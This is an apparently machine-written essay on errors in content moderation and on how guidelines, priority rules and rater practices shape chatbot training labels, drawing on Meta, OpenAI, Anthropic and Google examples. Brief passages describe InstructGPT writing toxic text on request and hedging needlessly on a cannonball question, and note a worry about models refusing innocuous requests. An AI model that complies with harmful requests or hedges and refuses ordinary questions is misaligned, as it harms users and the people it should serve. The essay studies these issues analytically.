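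Appeals suggest far more error. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that platforms in the European Union reversed around 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes between users and platforms under the Digital Services Act, reviewed more than 1,400 cases in which a platform had refused to remove reported hate speech. It overturned 70% of those refusals, with rates from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok, according to Courthouse News's coverage of the body's *Transparency Report* (2026).

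People mostly contest decisions they think are wrong, so these figures do not measure the overall error rate. They also mix clear mistakes with borderline cases that another moderator might have decided differently. A better estimate would require people outside the company to check random samples of both removed and surviving posts. Facebook keeps separate error rates for moderators and automated systems, but in 2021 it refused to give them to the Oversight Board. EU law now requires platforms to report the error rates of their automated systems, according to the European Commission.

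Meta has been replacing many of its moderators with AI. It reports that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people, but employees quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) say its AI struggles with nuance, especially outside English. Models that read a policy directly can also disagree about which part applies. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found this with two models applying the rules of the social network Bluesky.

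### Missing exceptions and missing context

Moderators can apply their guidelines consistently and still all be wrong. The Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* decision concerns a Croatian video based on the Pied Piper story. In the video, a piper lures rats out of the town of Knin and into a tractor, and they disappear forever. Croatian forces retook Knin in 1995, and some of the ethnic Serbs who fled left on tractors. The video never names Serbs, but commenters plainly understood that the rats represented them.

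Users reported the post 397 times. Croatian-speaking moderators made about 40 decisions on it, found no violation each time, and never escalated it. After several of these decisions, an automatic system began rejecting further reports. The Board inferred that moderators had consistently read the hate speech rule as requiring an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. Meta at first held that the post broke only the spirit of the policy, then decided that it had also broken the letter and that every earlier review had been mistaken. The moderators had all agreed, and a spot check by colleagues who read the rule the same way would have confirmed their decisions.

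Meta told the Oversight Board that it prefers moderators not to infer a user's intent, since this reduces subjectivity and bias and makes the rules workable at scale. Under its policy on dangerous organizations, the default is to remove a post when the user's intent is unclear. This approach probably makes decisions more uniform, but moderators often need to consider intent to recognize satire and news reporting. The Board restored a satirical meme about Armenians that Facebook had removed as hate speech, and questioned whether moderators had the time and resources to review satire.

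Other failures come from the document itself. In 2017, Facebook wrote an exception that let users discuss the prison conditions of people it had designated as dangerous, partly because of concern about Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the militant Kurdistan Workers' Party. When the company moved to a new review system in 2018, it failed to transfer the exception. In 2021, two moderators in turn applied the guidelines they had and judged that a post about Öcalan's solitary confinement broke the rules, as the Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation* decision recounts. Facebook discovered the omission only because the user appealed to the Board. The exception had been secret, so nobody outside the company could have noticed it was missing.

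A faulty example can do similar damage. After The Intercept published its article, Meta said that one of the posts marked "Allow" in its training materials, a slur aimed at a 17-year-old, should have been an example of content to remove. Moderators who followed the example would have consistently allowed similar posts.

### Old labels after a policy change

Labels reflect the policy in force when a moderator applied them. The comparison between a reporter and a rat would be labeled acceptable in data from 2020 and a violation in data from 2026. A model trained on both would learn from contradictory labels, even though every moderator had followed the rules.

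A large revision can affect whole categories of posts at once. In January 2025, Meta rewrote its hate speech policy. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) records that the new version expressly allowed allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. The training materials also dropped the ban on generalizations about a group's behavior, so "Immigrants are all thieves" became acceptable. Any filter trained on earlier decisions would keep removing such posts until Meta corrected it. Past error rates are also hard to compare with current ones, because loosening a rule can change the number of mistakes even if people work just as carefully.

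Most old labels remain correct after a revision, so a team could relabel only the posts that the revision affects. To find them, it needs to know which version of the guidelines applied and which clause the moderator relied on. A record that a post "violates hate speech" is too coarse for this. In the Öcalan case, Facebook told the Board that it could not determine how many posts it had removed while the exception was missing. The Board still recommended that, where necessary, the company exclude decisions resulting from that error from the data used to train its automated systems, which is good advice but hard to follow without a record of the reasons for each decision.

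### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers have long debated a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometers an hour is a rule, because the legislature decides in advance what counts as too fast. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a police officer or judge decides afterwards what was reasonable. The 100,000-follower test is a rule, while a test of whether someone plays a significant part in public life would be a standard.

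Rules take effort to write but little effort to apply, which matters when the same question comes up millions of times. Meta told the Oversight Board, during a review that began in October 2021, that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. Meta could weigh context carefully in few of those. Rules also give users more warning of what will happen to a post, and leave less room for a moderator's prejudices. Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines make the chosen belief visible, so people can challenge it. This advantage largely disappears if the company keeps the detailed version secret.

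The case for standards is that nobody can foresee every post, so a rule always covers some posts it wasn't meant to cover and misses others it was. The old public figure rule was meant to protect open debate about powerful people, but it also exposed junior reporters to abuse. Moderators allowed the Knin cartoon because they read the hate speech rule strictly. Adding rules can create distinctions that are easy to apply but hard to defend. Under the 2025 training materials, "Migrants are no better than vomit" stays up, but "Muslims make me want to throw up" comes down because it claims that a group causes sickness. A moderator applying a standard against dehumanizing language could treat both as violations, but two moderators applying it might disagree about many milder posts.

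Meta handles so many posts that rules are hard to avoid for the first decision, and standards are practical only for the small share of posts that specialists see. The company already works roughly this way. Its policy team can remove a post for breaking the spirit of a policy, and under the 2020 proposal the same team would decide who counts as a limited scope public figure. The system is weakest where moderators pass posts to specialists, because a moderator trained to apply a rule literally has little reason to notice that the rule has missed its purpose. In a June 2026 decision about a disabled Instagram account, the Oversight Board (2026) was still asking Meta to prioritize human review of edge cases and to let users explain their appeals in writing.

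## How guidelines settle conflicts between good qualities

Content moderators mostly decide whether a post breaks a rule, but raters who compare chatbot answers have to weigh several good qualities, and an answer that is better in one respect can be worse in another. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who has to address a company's board in 30 minutes. The user wants a punchy paragraph stating, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%. One chatbot might write exactly that, while another might add that the savings depend on the company. The first answer is more helpful, at least in doing what the user asked, and the second is more truthful. Two careful raters could agree on this and still prefer different answers.

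Many guidelines therefore include a priority rule, which fixes which quality should win when two of them conflict.

### InstructGPT's two priorities

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each request. The researchers wanted answers to be helpful, truthful and harmless. They told raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because that was what the researchers really cared about.

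Training the model to be harmless would have required deciding which requests it should refuse, and the researchers left that decision for later. A request for toxic text, for example, could come from a harasser or from a developer who needs examples to train a filter. Different applications also carry different risks, so the researchers thought the limits should probably be adjustable. They also worried that a model trained to refuse some requests would start refusing innocuous ones. The priority changed between training and testing because of this unsolved design problem, not because of the raters' own values.

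The instructions for the final evaluations were more complicated than a simple ranking of qualities. Raters normally had to place the more truthful and harmless answer above the more helpful one, but they had to do the opposite if three conditions all held:

- one answer was much more helpful than the other
- that answer was only slightly less truthful or harmless
- the task did not seem to be in a high-stakes area, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice

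If two answers were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, raters had to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user. They could declare a tie if it was unclear which one that was. For borderline cases, they had to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

Raters following the training priority should prefer the confident paragraph about cloud costs. Raters following the evaluation instructions should prefer the answer with the caveat, unless they think an unfounded guarantee is only slightly untruthful and a board presentation is not high-stakes. Two raters could follow the instructions faithfully and disagree about both of those judgments.

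A strict order of qualities, like the one in the NVIDIA guidelines, leaves raters less discretion, but it lets a tiny advantage in the first quality outweigh a serious defect in the second. OpenAI's exception avoids this by giving raters some discretion.

The researchers reduced raters' discretion in one respect by replacing a broad question with narrower ones, such as whether an answer denigrates a protected group or contains violent content. Raters had at first judged whether each answer was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how people would use it.

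### Agreement rates and effects on the model

The raters who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time, and a second group who produced none of it agreed 77.3%. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates quite high for such a complex task, and note that researchers in an earlier project on summaries had agreed 73% of the time. With two answers to choose from and few ties, chance agreement is about 50%, so the two groups' rates correspond to kappas of roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

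The second group's higher figure is a little surprising, because those raters had taken no screening test, while OpenAI had selected the first group partly for agreeing with its researchers, aiming for about 75% agreement on both rankings and the flagging of sensitive text. Whatever the reason, the raters selected this way did not agree with one another more than the unselected raters did.

Both rates are averages over all kinds of comparison, so they don't show how often raters agreed when helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness. The training data can't show this either, because most comparisons were given to only one rater to keep costs down.

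InstructGPT behaved much as one would expect from a model trained to put helpfulness first. When users explicitly asked for toxic text, it wrote far more of it than GPT-3, the model it was built on. Ouyang and colleagues describe its tendency to follow harmful instructions as perhaps its greatest limitation. They did not train a second version that put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so it is unknown how much of this behavior came from the priority rule.

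Another instruction may have made InstructGPT hedge unnecessarily. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain knowledge. The reward model may then have learned to score hedged answers highly even when the outcome is fairly clear.

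Raters in the final evaluations preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, although they prioritized different qualities than raters did during training. Most of those comparisons probably did not depend on a conflict between helpfulness and either truthfulness or harmlessness.

### What a priority rule does to agreement and rewards

A small calculation shows how a priority rule changes the data. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers. In 60 pairs, one answer is better in every respect and every rater chooses it. In the other 40, one answer is more helpful and the other is safer. Without a rule, each rater independently favors the helpful answer in 60% of these conflicts. Two raters agree on a conflict when both favor helpfulness or both favor safety, which happens with probability

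0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

They therefore agree on about 21 of the 40 conflicts, and on 81 of the 100 pairs. Now suppose the developer adds a rule that helpfulness comes first, and raters follow it 95% of the time. The probability of agreeing on a conflict becomes

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

If the helpful answer wins a share p of the conflicts, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a best-fitting score gap of ln(p / (1 − p)) for a reward model trained on these choices. The gap is about 0.41 without the rule (p = 0.6) and about 2.94 with it (p = 0.95).

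| | No rule | Helpfulness first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the 40 conflicts | 52% | About 90% |
| Agreement on all 100 pairs | 81% | 96% |
| Kappa on the 40 conflicts | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Kappa on all 100 pairs | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Reward gap on the conflicts | 0.41 | 2.94 |

The kappas are based on a chance agreement rate of 50%, which assumes that the two answers appear in random order. Without the rule, the moderate overall kappa of 0.62 combines perfect agreement on the easy pairs with almost no agreement beyond chance on the conflicts. A team that checked only the overall figure could easily conclude that its raters were a bit careless.

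If raters followed a safety-first rule equally often, agreement and the kappas would be the same. But the reward gap would be −2.94 instead of 2.94, and the model would learn the opposite preference. High agreement is therefore no evidence that the developer chose the right priority.

The larger gap also has a stronger effect on the chatbot. When developers train a chatbot on these scores, they usually add a penalty, of strength β, for drifting too far from its original behavior. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original odds of giving the helpful answer rather than the safe one by e^(gap/β). If a chatbot starts out giving each kind of answer half the time and β is 1, it will end up giving the helpful answer in 60% of conflicts when its raters had no rule, and in 95% when they had one. If β is 0.2, the figures are 88% and practically 100%. A weak penalty can thus turn a modest majority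 among raters into a much larger one in the chatbot's answers.

The raters in this example have the same values as before, and without the rule they would still choose the safe answer in 40% of the conflicts. The rule makes the chatbot more predictable, which benefits a developer who has good reasons to put helpfulness first. But anyone who later studied the labels without knowing about the rule would wrongly conclude that the raters almost all favored helpfulness.

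### Inferring priorities from existing labels

Public datasets seldom record which qualities a rater weighed. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, propose a way to infer this from the labels. They start with a list of principles, such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm", and ask of each principle separately which of two answers fits it better, if either does. Every pair of answers then falls into one of three classes:

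- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors one of the answers, and none favors the other.
- **Conflict:** at least one principle favors each answer.
- **Indifference:** no principle favors either answer.

Principles conflict when they favor different responses. For example, "Take an aspirin" may fit "be helpful" better, while "See a doctor" fits "refer to experts" better. The rater then has to decide which principle matters more. In a consensus case, the principles favor the same response, so the rater has no discretion. In a case of indifference, they favor neither response, so a rater who cannot declare a tie has to choose on some other basis.

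Buyl and colleagues then define three measures of how a rater uses this discretion. Discretion arbitrariness is the share of consensus cases in which the rater chose the answer that the principles opposed. Principle supremacy compares two principles at a time. It is the share of conflicts between them in which the rater sided with the first. Principle priority condenses all these pairwise results into a single weight w for each principle, chosen so that

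supremacy of c over d ≈ σ(w(c) − w(d))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, applied to principles instead of answers. Chess ratings similarly predict the result of a game from the difference between two players' ratings. In the worked example, helpfulness has a supremacy of 0.60 over safety without the rule, where their weights differ by 0.41, and 0.95 with the rule, where they differ by 2.94.

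The researchers applied these measures to two public datasets about safe chatbot behavior, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. They used 21 principles from a project in which Anthropic asked members of the public to help write rules for a chatbot. Between 15% and 20% of the pairs were conflicts. If 20 rather than 40 of every 100 pairs in the worked example were conflicts between helpfulness and safety, the priority rule would raise overall agreement from 90% to 98%.

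In HH-RLHF, raters gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom. That order makes sense because the raters were choosing the less harmful answer. No principle prevailed in all its conflicts, so the raters treated none of them as an absolute rule.

In the consensus cases, human labels went against the consensus 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues see this as evidence that raters often use their discretion arbitrarily, and they compare current practice to a kangaroo court.

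### Why the labels may be less arbitrary than they look

That comparison seems too harsh, because the original raters had never seen the 21 principles. Anthropic had largely let them use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. A rater who preferred the clearer or better-informed answer could therefore go against the consensus for a good reason that was not on the list. The definition of consensus also sets a low bar. If one principle favors an answer and the other 20 favor neither, the case counts as a consensus, and a rater's choice of the other answer counts as arbitrary.

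The researchers also used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which answer each principle favored, and some of its judgments are odd. In one pair from HH-RLHF, a user says they want to use online dating to find a rich man for his money. The first answer admits to having little experience of online dating, calls the plan unhealthy and urges caution. The second only suggests that the user might be happier doing something else with their time. GPT-4o judged that five principles, including "be helpful" and "avoid harm", favored the first answer, while "avoid professional advice" and "avoid human-like identity" favored the second. The identity judgment makes some sense, since a chatbot has no dating experience, but few people would see this pair as a serious clash of values.

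GPT-4o's own preferences went against the consensus less than 1% of the time because, as Buyl and colleagues point out, it was largely agreeing with itself. The 28.9% therefore combines careless labels, reasonable disagreement with the list, and mistakes by GPT-4o, and the study can't separate them. The figure for PKU-SafeRLHF might be lower because its instructions were more structured, with raters checking answers against 19 categories of harm. It could equally be lower because the two datasets contain different questions and answers.

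The framework is more informative about how priorities pass from raters to models, because that comparison applies the same principles to both sets of choices. Buyl and colleagues measure the difference with "discretion discrepancy", roughly the share of pairs of principles that two raters rank in opposite orders. Reward models that they trained on the human labels ranked 14% to 21% of the pairs differently from the human raters. On HH-RLHF, these models went against the consensus in about 22% of cases, less often than people did. Some of the human deviations were probably slips with no pattern for a reward model to learn.

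Chatbots trained with those reward models did much worse. On HH-RLHF, the discrepancy was 44% for one chatbot and 71% for the other, hardly different from before the training. Buyl and colleagues suggest that this training may fail to pass human priorities on to the chatbot. However, they measured a chatbot's priorities by asking it which of two existing answers was better, and one chatbot went against the consensus in about two thirds of cases, which is worse than guessing. That chatbot may have been bad at the comparison task, and the experiment did not measure what it would write in reply to a user.

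### How far more rules can reduce discretion

Buyl and colleagues expect adding rules to have only a limited effect on how much discretion raters have. A new principle reduces indifference by covering some pairs that no other principle covers, but it can also contradict existing principles. Removing controversial principles, or making principles more specific, reduces conflict but leaves more pairs uncovered.

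A priority rule partly avoids this problem, since it settles conflicts without changing which principles apply. But a strict order of 21 principles has to give acceptable results for all 210 pairs. If "avoid professional advice" always came before "be helpful", raters would have to reward a chatbot for declining to explain how to treat a blister. Guidelines can add exceptions for such cases, as OpenAI did, but raters then have to judge whether an exception applies.

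Razeghi (2026) draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, to argue in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that this difficulty is permanent. A clearly stated principle can still leave open which features of a case matter, what the principle requires there, and how much it should count against other principles. Someone has to settle these questions before applying the principle. Adding more principles doesn't remove this step, because the new ones also need interpreting. For instance, applying a rule about when to make an exception requires judging whether the case is exceptional.

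This seems right, but it shows only that some discretion must remain, not that it has to be large. The detailed criteria in the Twitter experiment removed most of the disagreement between raters, although every rater still had to interpret them. Razeghi also relies on the results of Buyl and colleagues, and suggests that raters who went against a consensus had misread or ignored the text of the principles, but nobody had shown them that text.

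OpenAI's Model Spec, a detailed public document on how its models should behave, is a better test of what careful drafting can achieve. Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that each put two values in conflict. They had three leading AI models read the whole document and judge whether answers from OpenAI's models complied with it. Across 5,000 answers, agreement among the three judges was only 0.42 (Fleiss' kappa).

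In one case, a parent with religious objections to evolution and climate change wanted a homeschool science curriculum that omitted both topics. One judge accepted the curriculum because everything in it was true, but another rejected it as inaccurate because it left out two well-established theories. The document required factual accuracy but did not specify whether an omission could violate that requirement.

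The study also found both problems that Buyl and colleagues describe. Some requests for risky information had plausible research uses, so answering broke a safety rule and refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defense, all of OpenAI's models declined to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges found every response compliant, so the document provided no basis for preferring the more useful refusals.

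These requests were deliberately difficult, and many were chosen because leading models had answered them differently. In a random sample of the generated requests, all five OpenAI models complied 76% of the time, compared with 18% for the requests on which they had differed most. The rate would presumably be even higher for everyday questions. The Model Spec probably settles most of what users ask and leaves discretion mainly where values conflict.

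Better drafting can reduce that discretion further. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) examined 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Five AI models judged whether answers from real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that answers should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in more than 85% of them.

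He and colleagues tried two remedies borrowed from law. One was to rewrite a rule until judges with different approaches to interpretation agreed about it more often, much as a government agency turns a vague statute into detailed regulations. The other was to leave the rule alone and prescribe how to read it, for example strictly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. Both made the verdicts significantly more consistent, but some disagreement remained. Many of the prescribed readings helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. The researchers tested these readings on the five most disputed rules, so the gains might be smaller for other rules.

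Rewriting rules to maximize agreement is risky because a rule that every answer satisfies would produce perfect agreement. He et al. therefore include a penalty for undesirable rules in their formula, but someone still has to decide what makes a rule undesirable.

Courts also limit discretion by following precedent. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a comparable method for labeling large amounts of text. When several models disagree about an item, experts decide it, and their decision goes into the guidelines, where it can guide many later judgments. This seems a better use of effort than trying to foresee every conflict, because the new rules address cases that have already caused trouble. New kinds of cases will still arise, but each decision leaves fewer for raters to settle alone.

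Razeghi wants a record of why one principle overrode another wherever discretion remains, comparable to a judge's written opinion. A label that only marks one answer as better doesn't include that reasoning. PKU-SafeRLHF partly addresses this by collecting separate labels for which answer is more helpful and which is safer. Raters can then report a conflict without resolving it, and a developer who later changes which quality takes priority can reuse the same labels. The developer still has to choose how to combine the two, but can do so openly and in one place instead of leaving the choice to thousands of separate judgments.

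## Judging by the developer's rules instead of one's own needs

A priority rule determines which quality comes first, but raters still have to work out what the user wanted. Suppose someone who wants their boiler repaired without starting a quarrel pastes an email to their landlord into a chatbot and writes "make this shorter". If the shorter email achieves that, the chatbot's answer was good, and the user will know within days. A rater who reads the conversation later sees only a request to shorten an email. The rater has to guess the purpose and score the answer by a standard someone else wrote, and will never learn whether the email worked.

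The two judgments often agree, since an answer that ignores the request is bad by either standard. They are most likely to differ when the text leaves out part of the user's purpose, or when the guidelines reward something the user doesn't care about. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of software developers' conversations with an AI assistant, has raters estimate whether the user was satisfied rather than whether the answer was correct. Its labeling protocol describes correctness as extremely hard to judge without fully understanding the user's intent and task. Raters base their estimate mainly on what the user wrote next, and choose "Cannot Judge" if they have no firm answer after about three minutes.

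### OpenAI's Project Lily

OpenAI has raters reconstruct the user's purpose explicitly. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, described the process for the news site 404 Media, using internal documents and an interview with someone who works on the project. Hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, after a filter has tried to remove personal information. Each task has three stages:

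1. The rater reads the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation. Sometimes a summary of the user's earlier activity appears above it, with details such as where the person may live.
2. The rater summarizes what the user seems to be asking ChatGPT to do.
3. The rater scores and critiques a set of ChatGPT answers, following an instruction guide.

According to the guide, an excellent answer understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style. Raters also check that answers don't present ChatGPT as a person and aren't sycophantic, meaning they don't flatter users or agree just to please them. Raters escalate conversations that contain personal information or raise safety concerns.

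For the landlord email, a rater might write that the user wants a shorter complaint about a boiler, and then compare several drafts. Writing this summary is sensible because it commits the rater to one reading before any scoring and lets anyone who checks the work see whether a low score came from a poor answer or a misread request. But nothing in Cox's account suggests that users get to correct the summary. If most raters miss the user's wish to avoid a quarrel, they will agree with one another and favor a draft that is short but too blunt.

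The guide can also replace the user's taste. Some people want no warmth from a chatbot, and a rater who shares that preference still has to reward an appropriately warm answer. OpenAI may be right that most users like some warmth, but the label measures how well an answer fits the guide, and an individual user could react quite differently.

Raters also have different incentives from users, because they need to produce ratings and critiques that a reviewer will accept, while users need an answer that works. A follow-up article, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), draws on interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects and on further documents. Reviewers check other contractors' work and look for signs that a rater has secretly used AI, such as repetitive wording or very fast completion. They may not tell raters what made them suspicious.

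A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. We can't tell from one anonymous account how common this is, but it shows that a label can look like a preference even when the rater had no interest in the answer.

### Rating on behalf of other people

Google has long had raters judge search results on behalf of other people. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) puts the workforce at about 16,000 people, all employed by outside vendors. The edition in force in October 2026, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), is 182 pages long. Raters must represent people in their "rating locale", the place and language they work on. They must follow the guidelines' instructions and examples and set aside their own opinions, preferences, religious beliefs and political views.

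In Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2019), this section was called "Raters Must Represent the User". The new heading is more realistic, because raters know nothing about the person who typed the query and can only think about people in general. Google also requires raters to turn off their ad blockers so that they see a page as most visitors would.

This task is partly descriptive, because raters predict what other people would find helpful, and partly prescriptive, because they use Google's idea of helpfulness to do it. When it published the full guidelines, Google (2015) acknowledged that they reflect "what Google thinks search users want".

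Google asks its raters for two separate scores, so like the PKU-SafeRLHF raters, they can report a conflict between qualities without deciding which matters more. Page Quality measures how well a page achieves its purpose and how much people can trust it, while Needs Met measures how well a result serves the person who typed the query. An excellent page about the history of boilers would get a high Page Quality score but a low Needs Met score if the query was about repairing one.

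Google then combines the Needs Met scores across a sample of queries into a figure from 0 to 100 called information satisfaction. Rijo cites court testimony by Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, who estimated that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower the figure by about half a point. The figure is based on raters' predictions of searchers' satisfaction, with no input from the people who made the original searches.

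Research on conversations suggests that people are not very good at such predictions. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), raters compared 175 pairs of dialogues and chose the system the user would find more satisfying, or rated the two about the same. Their criteria included helpfulness, tone, clarity and fit with the user's way of communicating. Two raters judged each pair and agreed only 47.4% of the time, a kappa of 0.189.

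*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) found similarly low agreement when outsiders rated users' conversations with systems that recommend products. Alpha was 0.28 for the user's satisfaction and 0.14 for how human the system seemed. A single rater's satisfaction score had a reliability of 0.30. Averaging several raters' scores raised this to 0.69, but it can't add information about the user that none of the raters had.

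Google tests proposed changes on users as well as raters. In 2023, according to Rijo, it ran 124,942 side-by-side experiments, in which raters compare results with and without a proposed change, and 16,871 experiments on live traffic. Live tests can reveal changes that raters like but users don't. The published totals don't show how often that happens, though few organizations have better data on the question.

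### Questions outside a rater's expertise

Raters sometimes have to judge answers on subjects they don't understand. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* described a rule change for raters of Google's chatbot Gemini, based on internal guidance that TechCrunch had seen. The raters worked for the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. Previously, they could skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise in a field such as coding or math. The new instruction was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". They now had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they didn't know. They could still skip prompts with a lot of missing information, or with harmful content that required special consent forms.

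Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a rater with no scientific background who is given a niche cardiology question. One rater objected that skipping was meant to pass such questions to someone better qualified. Google told Engadget that raters also give feedback on style, format and other factors, and that their ratings help measure its systems in aggregate but "do not directly impact our algorithms". A spokesperson added that the change shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, since raters were rating only the parts they understood.

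This reply is reasonable if Google collects separate scores, because someone who knows nothing about cardiology can still say whether a table is readable. It is much weaker for an overall verdict, because a layperson will probably prefer a clear but wrong answer to a clumsy but right one. The note about missing expertise helps only if Google then treats that verdict differently. NVIDIA avoided the problem by requiring a relevant degree for science questions and having raters skip requests for medical advice.

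A patient who asks about a heart condition usually isn't an expert, which is a good reason to have someone qualified check the answer. A rater who knows no more than the patient can't do that.

### Raters without a rulebook

Anthropic's HH-RLHF labels, collected for its 2022 paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, came from crowdworkers who largely followed their own intuitions. Minimal instructions let raters reward qualities that nobody at the company thought to write down. They also bring raters' choices closer to what the raters would want for themselves, although the raters still aren't the people who will use the chatbot.

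The drawback is that raters may be answering different questions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) For the landlord's email, one rater might favor a reply that explains the tenant's rights, another might want sympathy about the cold flat, and another might just want an email that is ready to send. A developer would be wrong to treat their disagreement as a difference in values, since they might all agree if the question were clearer.

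Ghafouri and colleagues also question whether raters have a preference to report at all. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people asked the same political question months apart gave almost random answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot, based on whatever the question brings to mind.

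The researchers looked for this in two training datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which the same person had often scored identical or similar items. They counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a scale of up to 100.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of similar items scored by the same rater | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 20% | 36% |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56% | 37% |

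One rater scored the same exchange, in which a user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls a harm score of 100, but gave 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

Inconsistency is less common in the data as a whole. In PRISM, the median rater was inconsistent on more than half of their pairs, but only a fifth of all pairs were inconsistent, so the more consistent half of the raters must have supplied most of the data. In PluriHarms, 71% of scores for prompts with equivalent meanings were within 15 points of each other. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences.

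They also examined 44 cases in PRISM in which a rater gave identical exchanges inconsistent scores. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, mostly because the content, such as a greeting, gave no basis for a stable preference. They classed 14 more as preferences formed on the spot, including one rater's scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. These classifications depend on the researchers' own reading of each case. A careless mouse movement could also produce a score of 10 for a friendly greeting, although they report that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks.

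In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, so their inconsistency had not simply averaged out. The scale may explain part of the difference in scores, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, removing inconsistent raters might mainly remove lenient ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

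These results weaken the case for relying on raters' own intuitions, since people with no settled view can't contribute one. Detailed guidelines would probably make the scores more stable, but would not turn them into preferences. A rater who scores every greeting 50 because a rule requires it would pass a consistency check without reporting anything about what they or any user wanted.

### Comparing raters with users

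The best test would have the people who asked the questions judge the answers, and raters judge the same answers by the guidelines. Such comparisons seem to be rare, but two recent studies come fairly close.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. An AI model plays the user and knows the full need behind the request. Two people rated 990 outcomes on a five-point scale, using the dialogue, the final answer and the titles and addresses of the open browser tabs. They could not see the full task description. An AI judge that took no part in the conversation also rated the outcomes.

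The two people agreed more closely with the outside judge (weighted kappas of 0.52 and 0.60) than with the simulated user, but the simulated user's ratings were better at separating successful outcomes from failed ones. One would expect this if outsiders share a view of what a good answer looks like but lack the information to tell whether it worked. The main weakness is that the simulated user was a model following a script, which is a poor substitute for someone who needs the task done.

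Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, used feedback from real users of a Chinese AI assistant to test how well AI models could predict users' reactions. The models judged 2,000 conversations, half of which had drawn good reactions and half bad. The best of 26 general-purpose models was right 75.3% of the time. It identified 89.1% of the good reactions but only 61.5% of the bad ones, and one of the weakest models identified just 11.6% of the bad ones. Verbosity was the most common kind of failure in the data. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models detect factual errors better than they detect long-winded or insensitive answers.

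A model trained on user feedback caught 72.4% of the bad reactions. Users' dislikes therefore follow patterns that an outsider can partly learn and that a developer could use to improve its guidelines. Human raters might do better or worse than these models, and a detailed guide might help either.

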